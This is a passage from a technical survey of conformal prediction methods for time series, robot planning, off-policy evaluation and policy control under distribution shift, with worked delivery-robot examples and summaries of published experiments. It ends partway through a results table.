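The experiments are more encouraging. On 4,227 daily time series with a rather inaccurate forecasting model and a 90 percent target, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 60 percent of outcomes. Weighting recent data more heavily, as in the previous section, raised this to 72 percent. Bhatnagar and colleagues' method reached 87 percent with intervals of about the same width. In the worst window of 20 steps, their method's exit rate differed from the target by 0.17 on average, versus 0.61 for split conformal prediction. If exits were independent with probability 0.1, this difference would be roughly 0.13. With a much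 more accurate forecasting model, split conformal prediction covered 90 percent and their method 88 percent, although their method's worst windows were still somewhat better.

### Controlling the threshold directly

Adaptive conformal inference can return an infinite envelope after a run of exits. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, avoid this by adjusting the threshold $q_t$ itself:

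$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha).$$

With η = 10 centimeters and α = 0.1, the tube's radius grows by 9 centimeters after a drive that exits the tube and shrinks by 1 centimeter after a drive that stays inside. If the scores are bounded, the same arithmetic as before proves long-run coverage. The engineer can run the method without knowing the bound, but needs it to calculate how quickly the average converges.

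This update corresponds to the proportional part of a PID controller, the standard device for keeping a temperature or speed at a set value. The integral part adds a correction based on the running total of excess exits. This correction guarantees long-run coverage even for unbounded scores, but the version the paper uses becomes infinite when the total grows too large, so the envelope can still be infinite in extreme cases.

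The third part is a second model that forecasts the next score's quantile. For the delivery robot, it could widen the tube on rainy mornings before the first exit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the full method on four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, using a second model that had learned from the forecasts' errors in other states. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the official forecasts' 80 percent intervals missed the outcome eight times and the corrected intervals missed it three times. Angelopoulos and colleagues expect large improvements only where the original forecasts have such systematic errors.

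### Letting the steps shrink

With a constant step size, the envelope never settles, even if the robot's behavior doesn't change. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that for independent data, envelopes with zero coverage and envelopes with full coverage both recur infinitely often. A small step size may make such envelopes extremely rare, but the threshold still doesn't converge.

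If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, such as $\eta_t=\eta_1 t^{-0.6}$, the threshold converges to the correct quantile for independent data, as long as the score function is fixed or itself converges. Long-run coverage still holds for arbitrary data. If scores lie between 0 and B, the average exit rate differs from α by at most

$$\frac{B+\eta_1}{\eta_T\,T}.$$

Small steps make the method slow to react. Suppose B is 10 meters and the first step is 1 meter. By drive 10,000 the step has shrunk to 4 millimeters, so each exit widens the tube by only 3.6 millimeters. If a damaged wheel then requires a tube half a meter wider, the robot must leave the envelope about 140 times before the tube is wide enough. The bound at drive 10,000 is 0.28, compared with 0.01 for a constant step of 10 centimeters.

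The engineer can reset the step to a larger value whenever a change seems likely, such as after a software update. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that long-run coverage still holds if resets are rare enough and the steps do not shrink too quickly.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) points out that most of these methods adjust only the threshold, not the predictor. For the delivery robot, they keep widening the tube around an outdated path.

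Several recent papers propose ways to correct outdated thresholds sooner. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) compares the exit rate with α over periods with many different starting points and uses the largest deviation to detect a shift. If α is 10 percent and the robot exits on 15 percent of drives in May and 5 percent of as many drives in June, the exit rate since May equals α, but the rate since June is only half of α. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) has the same goal.

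Other papers continue to look for methods that don't depend on one step size. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several PID controllers, and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses algorithms originally used to divide money among investments. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) instead addresses settings where the learner may receive only partial information about the outcome. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook, a 2025 paper by Areces and colleagues extends the convergence result for shrinking steps to dependent data, if the model becomes accurate in the long run.

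### Is a round a step or an episode?

The delivery robot makes 20 drives a day and records 1,200 positions, one per second. If each second counts as a round, the average coverage converges 60 times faster in calendar time, but it is an average over seconds rather than whole drives. With α = 0.1, the robot could spend 6 seconds outside the envelope on every drive, so its whole-trajectory coverage would be zero.

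To limit exits to 10 percent of drives, the engineer can set α to 0.1/60 per second, by the same union bound as in the second section. But if γ = 0.005 and the working level starts at that α, a single exit pushes the level below zero. It takes 400 seconds to return to zero, so the envelope is trivial for nearly seven drives. A much smaller γ avoids this, but the envelope then adapts more slowly.

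Treating each drive as one round, with its largest scaled error as the score, gives the long-run rate that most users want. The tube also stays fixed during a drive, so the planner can commit to a route in advance. But the engineer can correct the tube only 20 times a day.

### Outcomes that arrive late

A planner often needs a forecast several seconds ahead, and the engineer can't check it until those seconds have passed. Gibbs and Candès listed delayed outcomes as an open problem in 2021. Bhatnagar and colleagues use a separate copy of the method for each look-ahead time and update all the copies once the whole forecast period ends.

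Dixit and colleagues also keep a separate working level for each look-ahead time but update it at every step. At second 30, for example, they check whether the error of the five-second forecast made at second 25 lies within the current five-second region. This lets them calibrate during a single run without earlier episodes. However, the planner at second 25 used the region available then, not the one from second 30. The two regions are the same only for one-step-ahead forecasts, which are the only forecasts the paper's guarantee covers.

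The arithmetic proof would extend to longer look-ahead times if each outcome were checked against the region issued with its forecast. If each round's result arrives d rounds late, up to d further exits can occur before the correction takes full effect. The bound on the excess exit rate therefore grows by at most d/T, where T is the number of rounds whose results have arrived.

### When the planner cannot use the envelope

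An infinite region leaves the planner no admissible route. Dixit and colleagues therefore cap the region at the largest error that is physically possible, given how fast the obstacle can accelerate. They also keep the working level between 0 and 1. Strictly speaking, this limit on the level breaks the proof, because raising a negative level to 0 discards part of the running count of exits that the rule still has to offset. An engineer can avoid this by keeping the negative level and using the capped region in place of the infinite one.

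A cap doesn't always help. The delivery robot's speed limiter allows 1.5 meters per second, so the cap for a ten-second forecast is a circle with a 15-meter radius, which may still block the yard.

Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone that had to dodge a frisbee, with 1,000 throws for each permitted exit rate. The drone replanned 20 times a second, looked ten steps ahead and calibrated its regions on the last 30 measurements. At a permitted rate of 2.5 percent, the planner found an admissible route in 83.8 percent of the simulations, and the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2 percent of those. At 5 percent, the figures were 80.9 and 100 percent.

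A planner that used a Kalman filter and assumed normally distributed errors found a route in more than 97 percent of simulations at both settings, and always avoided the frisbee when it did. The adaptive method let the drone pass closer, with an average minimum distance 55 to 64 percent of the Kalman planner's. Dixit and colleagues fairly describe this as less conservative, but the drone had no admissible plan in nearly a fifth of the simulations. They attribute these failures to sudden changes in the size of the regions when the update step is too large. Their safety theorem doesn't apply to those runs because it assumes that a route exists at every time step.

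*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same regions to build shields that restrict a planner's actions in partly observable environments.

### Adjusting the decision instead of the envelope

If a pedestrian on the far side of the yard does something unexpected, the envelope around all pedestrians grows and may stop a robot that was never near that person. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid this by adjusting the robot's behavior directly. A single number λ determines how boldly it acts. After each round the engineer observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and updates

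$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\varepsilon-\ell_t),$$

where ε is the acceptable average loss.

The trivial envelope no longer provides a safe fallback, so the engineer has to supply one. The theorem assumes that there is a value $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ such that, if λ stays at or below it for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most ε. If λ doesn't start far below this value, the average loss after t ≥ K rounds is then at most

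$$\varepsilon+\frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta+K}{t}.$$

For example, λ could be the delivery robot's top speed, and the loss could be 1 for each drive with an emergency stop and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1 meters per second, each drive with an emergency stop lowers the top speed by 9.5 centimeters per second, and each drive without one raises it by 0.5 centimeters per second. If the top speed starts at 1.2 meters per second and the robot never needs an emergency stop when the top speed is 0.3 or below, K is 1. The number of drives with an emergency stop can then exceed 5 percent of all drives by at most ten.

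Allowing K to exceed 1 matters for robots that need several steps to brake or turn. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) applies the same kind of bound to several robots that observe outcomes with a delay.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the idea by having a simulated robot navigate a crowded crossing recorded on video. The parameter λ set the penalty for coming close to people, and the target was an average distance of at least two meters from the nearest person. With three of the four step sizes, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. With the smallest, it took 20 seconds and collided with someone. A planner based on adaptive conformal inference took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every step size tested.

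These results come from one scene, and the recorded pedestrians could not react to the robot. Some collisions occurred because an oversized region stopped the robot and people then walked into the robot, which real pedestrians would mostly avoid.

The target was also a poor measure of safety. A planner that ignored people kept an average distance of 4.1 meters, twice the target, and still collided with someone. A guarantee on average loss is better suited to losses that add up. In another of the paper's simulations, the method adjusted the speed of a conveyor belt so that a robot failed to grasp at most 5 percent of items, and it did about as well as a speed chosen with full knowledge of the failure rates. Each failed grasp did about the same harm, whenever it happened. For collisions, the loss would have to count collisions, and the average would settle at ε only after some had occurred.

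## Reusing old episodes after the agent's policy changes

After a software update, an engineer may have a thousand drives under the old policy and none under the new one. Adjusting the tube during operation would help only after the robot had started to leave it. But the engineer can calculate the effect of an update, unlike that of wear or weather, if both policies choose actions at random with known probabilities and the yard responds to each action as before. The engineer can then weight each old drive by how much more or less likely it is under the new policy.

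### Weighting old drives

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues developed this method, weighted conformal prediction, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). They focused mainly on changes in the distribution of a predictor's inputs, but their general theorem also covers a change of policy.

For this purpose, a trajectory includes the robot's actions as well as its positions. Let $w_i$ be the likelihood ratio of old drive i, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A candidate trajectory y for the next drive has its own ratio w(y). Old drive i then gets the weight

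$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{w_1+\dots+w_n+w(y)},$$

and the rest of the weight goes to the candidate. As with the fixed weights for drifting records, the threshold is the score at which the old drives reach 1 − α of the weight, and y belongs to the envelope if it scores no higher. Unlike those weights, these depend on what the robot did, and if the ratios are correct, coverage is at least 1 − α with no loss term.

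To see why, suppose we see all n + 1 drives but don't know which is new. Their joint probability is the product of every drive's probability under the old policy, multiplied by the new drive's ratio. Drive i is therefore the new one with probability proportional to its ratio. It follows that the new score exceeds the weighted 1 − α quantile of all the scores with probability at most α. The rule treats the unknown new score as infinite, which can only raise the threshold.

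Suppose the old policy passed the fountain on the left on 80 percent of drives and the new policy does so on 40 percent. A left-hand drive has a ratio of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a right-hand drive has a ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3. Of 100 calibration drives, 80 went left and 20 went right, so the left-hand ratios add up to 40 and the right-hand ratios to 60, for a total of 100. The ground on the right is rough, and every right-hand drive has a higher score than every left-hand one.

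For a left-hand candidate, the weights total 100.5, and the threshold must cover 90 percent of that, or 90.45. The left-hand drives contribute 40 and the 17 lowest-scoring right-hand drives contribute 51, so the threshold is the 97th smallest score. For a right-hand candidate, it is the 98th. With these thresholds, about 91 percent of the new drives stay inside the envelope. Without weights, the threshold would be the 91st smallest score, and only about 71 percent of the new drives would stay inside.

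The ratios exist only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take, so two deterministic controllers that steer differently have no usable ratio. The log must also contain everything that influenced the choice of action, an assumption that Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, calls "no unmeasured confounding". If a supervisor sent the robot left whenever the right side was icy, and the log doesn't record the ice, the recorded right-hand drives will look smoother than the future ones.

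Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, with test conditions that differed from the calibration conditions in a known way. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2 percent of outcomes against a target of 90 percent, and the weighted version covered 90.8 percent. But the weighted version's coverage varied more between random splits of the data, because it relies mostly on the few data points with large weights.

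### How quickly the old data run out

The usual measure of this effect is the effective sample size,

$$\hat n = \frac{(w_1+\dots+w_n)^2}{w_1^2+\dots+w_n^2}.$$

The effective sample size $\hat n$ is 50 for the 100 drives past the fountain. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran ordinary conformal prediction on an unshifted test set with only $\hat n$ calibration points, its coverage varied by almost the same amount as the weighted method's.

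A whole episode involves many decisions. If $s_t$ is the situation at step t and $a_t$ the action, the episode's ratio is the product

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

The probabilities of the world's responses to each action appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, and the engineer doesn't need to know them. Under the old policy the ratio averages 1, so the effective sample size is roughly n divided by the average squared ratio. If the ratios at different steps are independent, the average squared ratio for an episode is the product of the average squared ratios at each step, so it grows exponentially with the number of steps.

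Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy slightly prefers one of them. The effective sample size of 1,000 old episodes is then as follows.

| Probability of the preferred action | Average squared ratio per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 percent | 1.01 | 905 | 608 | 370 |
| 66 percent | 1.1 | 386 | 9 | less than 1 |

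In the second row, 50 steps reduce the effective sample size by a factor of $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, so a thousand episodes are worth about nine. Applying the formula to an actual log will often give a larger number, but only because the log is missing the rare episodes with the largest ratios.

The guarantee still holds in such cases, but the envelope includes some candidates whatever their scores. If the old ratios add up to 1,000, their expected total, any candidate with a ratio above 111 has more than 10 percent of the total weight and so always belongs to the 90 percent envelope. In the 50-step example, about one new episode in seven has a ratio that high.

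### Off-policy prediction in practice

Off-policy prediction means predicting what one policy will do from data gathered under another. The simplest setting is a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a situation, takes a single action and observes an outcome. In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022) weight each outcome by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the old one, averaged over the actions that could have led to it. This requires a model of how outcomes depend on actions. If the weights are wrong, coverage falls by at most half their average absolute error.

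In a simulation with four actions, 5,000 calibration points and a 90 percent target, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell from 90 to 85 percent as the new policy moved away from the old one. The weighted method's coverage stayed between 90 and 91 percent, while its intervals grew by about a tenth. Intervals taken directly from the outcome model had only 87 percent coverage at the largest shift, so calibration compensated for some of the model's errors. On real website recommendation data, the policy change instead made ordinary prediction sets too large and raised their coverage to 96 percent, while the weighted method stayed within one percentage point of 90 percent.

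For sequences of decisions, *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) predicts only the total reward of an episode. The right weight for a total is then the average product ratio over all episodes with that total and the same starting situation. Averaging usually lowers the mean squared weight and never raises it, so a user who needs only a summary of the trajectory gets more out of the old data.

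In a simulation, a shopkeeper ordered stock over 20 or 40 rounds. The old policy acted at random 40 percent of the time and optimally otherwise, while the new policies acted at random between 15 and 65 percent of the time. The conformal methods had better coverage than a standard importance-sampling method, whose coverage at 40 rounds was adequate only for new policies close to the old one.

The effective number of whole episodes depends heavily on the distance between the policies. With ten possible actions and 40 rounds, going from 40 to 50 percent random actions divides that number by about 4, but going from 40 to 65 percent divides it by about 2,800. Foffano and colleagues also considered training a neural network to predict the weights. They found this hard over long horizons because nearly all the ratios are close to zero and a few are huge, so most networks learn to output zero.

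Another approach selects old episodes instead of weighting them. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) keeps those whose actions match a randomly drawn sequence, and notes that the number kept falls exponentially with the number of decisions. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) handles episodes that never end by weighting only a limited number of steps and using a learned model of the later rewards. Errors in that model also reduce coverage.

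### Envelopes for whole trajectories

In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues (2024) build envelopes for the trajectories of several agents when one of them changes its policy. The other agents may react to the changed one, as long as they follow the same rules as before. Their action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities then cancel in the likelihood ratio between the new and old policies, so only the changed agent's action-probability ratios remain.

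The threshold depends on the candidate's own ratio, so computing the exact envelope would require checking every possible trajectory, which is infeasible with several agents. Kuipers and colleagues therefore use a single threshold, based on the largest ratio of any trajectory in the exact envelope. A larger ratio can only raise the threshold, so the resulting envelope contains the exact one and has at least its coverage. But they have to estimate the largest ratio by simulating the new policy in a learned model of the environment, and if the simulation misses that ratio, the envelope may be too small.

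In the first experiment, three simulated agents had to reach three landmarks. The agent whose policy changed took one fixed action in an extra 10 to 30 percent of steps. The weighted envelope met its 95 percent coverage target when this increase was 20 percent or less, but fell below the target for larger increases. Ordinary conformal prediction missed the target even at 10 percent, and across the experiments its coverage fell as much as 20 percentage points short. For predictions 12 steps ahead, between 1 and 7 percent of the weighted envelopes were infinite.

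The second experiment tested predictions of the positions of three simulated race cars four steps ahead. At the largest policy change in the published results, ordinary conformal prediction had 93.0 percent coverage and the weighted method had 95.5 percent, with a threshold about 10 percent higher. This was an easy test, since calibrating on data from the new policy gave only 94.2 percent coverage. The paper omits results for larger changes, which could make the envelope trivial.

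### When the old data shaped the new policy

So far the new policy has not depended on the calibration drives, but in practice an engineer often retrains the robot on its own log. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting change feedback covariate shift. Its main example is a protein engineer who measures some proteins, fits a model to the results and uses it to design a better one. The data determine which protein comes next, but the relationship between a protein and how well it works stays the same.

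Weighting old drives by ordinary likelihood ratios fails in this setting. Suppose the retrained robot mostly repeats the actions of whichever drive had the smallest error. Most of the weight then goes to that drive, whose error was small partly by luck, so the tube is too narrow.

The proof uses the probability that a given drive, say drive 17, was the new one. If it had been, the engineer would have trained the policy on the other old drives plus the drive that is actually new, and the resulting policy would have been different. The correct weight for drive 17 therefore uses that other policy. With such weights, Fannjiang and colleagues prove coverage of at least 1 − α for any training method that ignores the order of the data.

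With 99 old drives, this means training 100 policies for every candidate trajectory. For some simple models, such as ridge regression, a formula gives the results for all candidates after n + 1 fits. Otherwise it is easier to retrain the policy on half of the drives and calibrate on the other half. Given the training half, the new policy is fixed and independent of the calibration drives, so ordinary weights work again. But this leaves only half the drives for calibration, which is a problem when the effective sample is already small.

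### A guarantee for any known distribution

Splitting is harder when the agent learns continually and every new episode influences the next. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, show that a valid weighting exists even then. Let f be the joint density of all n + 1 episodes in order. Given the episodes without their order, the probability that episode i came last is

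$$p_i=\frac{\sum_{\text{orderings ending in } i} f(\text{ordering})}{\sum_{\text{all orderings}} f(\text{ordering})} .$$

With these probabilities as weights, coverage is at least 1 − α for every f. Exchangeability is the case in which all orderings are equally likely, so each weight is 1/(n + 1).

The theorem is rarely usable in this general form. Nine old drives and the new one have 3.6 million orderings, and with 99 old drives there are about $10^{158}$. The engineer would also have to know f, and someone who knew the distribution of the robot's trajectories would have little need for a distribution-free method. Even then, the envelope may be trivial. If each trajectory includes the robot's odometer reading, only one ordering is possible, so the new drive gets all the weight and the envelope excludes nothing.

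Most of f cancels if an agent chooses what to try next with known probabilities and the world's responses follow an unchanged rule. Only the agent's choice probabilities remain, which makes the calculation manageable. If the first n episodes are also independent draws from one distribution, the calculation has about (n + 1)(n + 2)⋯(n + t) terms after t rounds of feedback. With 99 initial episodes, that is 100 terms after one round and about 11 billion after five. Prinster and colleagues therefore calculate the weights from only the last few rounds, which makes the guarantee approximate.

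In a simulated protein-design task with ten rounds, using the last three or four rounds kept coverage at the target, but some of the intervals were infinite. Coverage fell below the target with ordinary conformal prediction and with the one-round method of Fannjiang and colleagues. In another test, an agent chose 70 data points in succession to improve its model. The new method again kept coverage at the target, but adaptive conformal inference did not.

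### Why choosing a policy is different

These guarantees apply to a policy that the engineer has already chosen, or to one that a known procedure produces from the data. They no longer hold if the engineer computes envelopes for several policies and deploys the policy whose envelope looks best, because that choice depends on the calibration errors.

For example, suppose ten policies each cause an emergency stop on 10 percent of drives, and the engineer estimates each rate from 50 separate drives. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 4 percent on average. An engineer who deploys that policy will see more than twice as many stops as expected.

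Conformal risk control provides part of the solution. It generalizes conformal prediction from exits to any loss between 0 and some maximum B. A setting λ, such as the tube's radius, determines the loss $L_i(\lambda)$ of each calibration episode. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

Here α is the acceptable expected loss. If the loss is 1 for an exit and 0 otherwise, then with 99 drives and α = 0.1 the rule allows nine exits, which is the usual threshold. The extra B is the worst possible loss on the next episode, so the chosen λ is at least as large as the one the engineer would choose if that loss were known. If a larger λ never increases the loss, the expected loss is therefore at most α.

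This last step fails for losses that can rise again as λ grows. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, separates the proof into two parts. Monotonicity makes the algorithm stable, meaning roughly that one more episode hardly affects the result, and stability controls the risk. Any other stable algorithm therefore controls the risk too. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, instead limit the choice to m settings and show that the expected loss exceeds α by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. With 100 settings and 1,000 episodes, this is about 0.07, ignoring constants, which is large when α is 0.1.

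### Conformal policy control

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to choosing a policy. The engineer starts with a safe policy whose expected loss is at most α and an optimized policy whose risk is unknown. The method finds a compromise between them in four steps.

1. Run the safe policy and record the actions and losses. Set some of these episodes aside for calibration.
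2. For a cap β on the likelihood ratio, define a compromise policy that takes each action with probability proportional to $\min(\pi_{\text{opt}},\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}})$. A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimized policy.
3. Start with a small β and increase it gradually. For each value, use likelihood ratios to estimate the compromise policy's loss from the calibration episodes. Include one imaginary episode with the maximum loss and the largest weight any new action could have. Stop when the weighted average first exceeds α, and keep the last β that passed.
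4. In operation, draw an action from the optimized policy and accept it with probability $\min(1,\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}/\pi_{\text{opt}})$. If it is rejected, draw again.

The last step, called rejection sampling, produces exactly the compromise policy without summing the probabilities of all possible actions, which would be infeasible if an action is a long text or a protein sequence.

Suppose the safe policy takes a shortcut on 10 percent of drives and the optimized policy takes it on 80 percent. In 1,000 drives under the safe policy, the robot made an emergency stop on 20 of the 100 drives by the shortcut and on 18 of the 900 by the long way. Each stop counts as a loss of 1, and α is 0.1. With β = 1, the compromise policy takes the shortcut on a third of drives, and the weighted average loss is 0.083. With β = 2, it takes the shortcut on half of drives, and the average is 0.114, which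 exceeds α. The highest acceptable cap is β ≈ 1.47, which allows the shortcut on 42 percent of drives. In operation, the robot accepts a proposed shortcut about 18 percent of the time and always accepts the long way.

The engineer doesn't need to assume that a higher cap is always riskier. The search starts at the safe end and accepts a cap only if every lower cap on the list has also passed. In place of monotonicity, the theorem requires the chosen cap to be stable. If replacing one calibration episode changes the cap by a fraction ε on average, the expected loss is at most

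$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon .$$

For α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.109. In the shortcut example, most replacements would barely change the cap, but replacing one shortcut drive that ended in a stop with one that didn't would raise it by about 10 percent.

The theorem for adjustable losses also requires the loss to change smoothly with the setting, and whether it does depends on the unknown environment. Policy control only requires the policy to change smoothly with β, and Prinster and colleagues prove that capping the likelihood ratio ensures this. The policy control theorem assumes exact weights, but after several rounds of updates these again involve all possible orderings of the data, so the experiments use approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

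### What the experiments found

Only two of the paper's three main experiments test policy control. The third tests risk control for a loss that isn't monotonic. It filtered a language model's answers to medical questions by removing claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Removing a true claim raises this share, so stricter filtering can increase the loss. The method kept the loss at or below every target level tested and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

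In the second experiment, an agent chose which data points to label in order to improve a prediction model, and some of the points were off-limits. Policy control kept violations at the permitted 20 percent on all three datasets while the model's error fell, in some cases lower than it did without control. The constraints were artificial, though, and the authors designed them to conflict with the agent's preferences.

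In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic imitation of protein design. Without control, more than 80 percent of the proposals soon broke the feasibility rules. Policy control kept the violation rate near the chosen level α, and with α above 0.6 the controlled model found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer trials. This supports the claim that safety and exploration can be compatible, but tolerating a violation rate above 60 percent makes sense only where a failure does little harm beyond wasting a trial.

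### Making an exit the loss

Conformal policy control limits an expected loss but doesn't produce an envelope, and two policies with the same expected loss may follow very different trajectories. To control exits, the engineer can first build an envelope from separate drives under the safe policy, then define the loss as 1 if a trajectory leaves the envelope and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then the exit probability. The method limits how far the new policy can depart from the old one instead of enlarging the envelope to fit the new policy.

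The envelope should be wider than the final target requires. If α is 0.1 and the safe policy already leaves the envelope on 10 percent of drives, there is no room to improve the policy. Calibrating the envelope at 5 percent would provide some.

This works best when the agent makes one important decision per episode, such as the choice of route. If the engineer applies the cap to a whole sequence of actions, the weights again multiply over the steps and the effective sample shrinks. Rejection sampling also becomes a problem, because a robot cannot take back the first 30 seconds of a drive and so would have to choose its entire sequence of actions before setting off. A separate cap of 1.1 on each of 60 decisions avoids the need to choose in advance, but even without renormalization it would allow a ratio of $1.1^{60}$, or about 300, over the whole drive. If other drivers in the yard change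 how they respond to the robot, even exact ratios give the wrong weights.

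## When the surroundings react to the agent

Likelihood ratios don't help if a car's planner always computes a single best route, as most planners do. A new envelope then leads to a new route, and the old episodes have no usable ratio for it. Lindemann and colleagues avoided this problem in their planner by assuming that the car doesn't change how people walk.

Suppose a car has to pass a pedestrian, and its planner keeps it outside a tube around the pedestrian's predicted path. With a wide tube, the car yields early and keeps its distance, so the pedestrian walks on as predicted. An engineer who calibrates on these drives sees small prediction errors and narrows the tube. The car then passes closer and the pedestrian steps aside, so the errors grow and the new tube is too narrow. A wider tube can also make people harder to predict, because they may step out in front of the car if they learn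 that it always yields.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift, one that the system itself causes. The general machine learning term is performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a distribution shift in response to the deployment of a predictive model. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020. A common example is a bank whose lending rules change how its customers borrow and repay.

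### From the radius to behavior and back

Each tube radius r leads to a policy for the car, and each policy leads to a distribution D(r) of pedestrian trajectories. Let T(r) be the radius that would contain a share 1 − α of those trajectories:

$$r \;\longrightarrow\; \text{policy } \pi(r) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{distribution } D(r) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{needed radius } T(r).$$

The planner's tube has coverage of at least 1 − α exactly when T(r) ≤ r. If T(r) = r, the radius r is a fixed point of T and the tube is just wide enough.

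The engineer can break this loop by keeping the planner's radius fixed at r. Fresh episodes collected with that radius are exchangeable with the next one, as long as pedestrians don't gradually change how they react. Ordinary calibration then gives a valid envelope, however strongly pedestrians respond to the car. This is enough for an evaluator, who only has to describe what happens. But if the planner adopts the new threshold, the policy changes again and the loop restarts.

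### Recalibrating after each deployment

Binny and Dixit deploy the planner with the current radii, collect new episodes, recalibrate, and repeat until the radii barely change. Each look-ahead time has its own radius, but one radius is enough to explain the theory.

Their proof measures the difference between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Let q(D) be the calibrated threshold under distribution D. The proof assumes that

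$$|q(D_1)-q(D_2)| \le L_{CP}\,W(D_1,D_2) \quad\text{and}\quad W(D(r_1),D(r_2)) \le L_{MPC}\,|r_1-r_2| .$$

The first constant limits how much the threshold responds to behavior, and the second limits how much behavior responds to the threshold. Together, the inequalities imply that one pass through the loop multiplies the distance between any two distributions by at most $\delta = L_{MPC}L_{CP}$.

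If δ < 1, each change is at most δ times the previous one, so the changes add up to a finite total and the process converges. There can't be two fixed points, because another round would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. Both results are part of Banach's fixed-point theorem. With δ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the fixed point about a thousandfold.

Suppose the needed radius in meters is T(r) = 1 − 0.25r. Recalibration then converges to 0.8 meters. If the reaction is stronger, with T(r) = 1.8 − 1.25r, the fixed point is still 0.8 meters, but recalibration no longer converges to it. A planner that starts at 0.9 meters moves to 0.68, then 0.96, then 0.60, and the swings keep growing.

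Binny and Dixit dampen such swings by averaging the old radius with the new threshold. In the second case, equal weights would change the factor from −1.25 to −0.125, and the process would converge quickly. But averaging can't make the process converge if a wider tube makes people so much less predictable that the factor is +1.25. Equal weights would only reduce it to 1.125, and no other weighting would bring it below 1.

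### Does the threshold vary smoothly?

Binny and Dixit cite results on how quantiles respond to distribution shifts and conclude that $L_{CP}$ is at most 1 under mild assumptions. Without further restrictions, however, no finite $L_{CP}$ exists. Suppose 90 percent of pedestrians follow the prediction exactly and the other 10 percent end up one meter away from it. The 90 percent quantile of the error is then 0. If the share who end up one meter away rises to 10.1 percent, the quantile jumps to one meter, although the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is only a millimeter. Any smaller rise would cause the same jump.

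The problem remains even when the errors are spread out. Suppose the error is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 meter, and half of the probability in the 2 centimeters below 0.9 meters moves to the 2 centimeters above. The Wasserstein distance is 0.02 centimeters, but the 90 percent quantile moves by 0.67 centimeters, 33 times as far. This ratio grows without limit as the two 2-centimeter intervals shrink.

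The second inequality can fail too. At some radius, the best route may switch from passing in front of the pedestrian to passing behind, and the pedestrian's behavior then changes abruptly. Binny and Dixit exclude abrupt switching and assume a strongly convex cost, but the requirement to stay outside a circle is not convex, since a route can go around the circle on either side.

Convergence follows if T(r) changes by less than r does over the range of radii the planner might use, even if neither inequality holds for all distributions. An engineer can check this roughly by measuring T at several radii.

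### What recalibration achieved

Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that start on a circle and have to cross it without colliding. Only one vehicle used an envelope in the two-vehicle runs, while all three did in the three-vehicle runs. The permitted exit rates were 15 and 10 percent. One-time calibration used 1,000 episodes at once, while the iterative methods spread 1,000 episodes over four rounds. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision. The table gives all results in percent, with exit rates averaged over look-ahead times.

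| Method | Exits, two vehicles | Collisions | Success | Exits, three vehicles | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No envelope | – | 43.0 | 57.0 | – | 35.2 | 24.5 |
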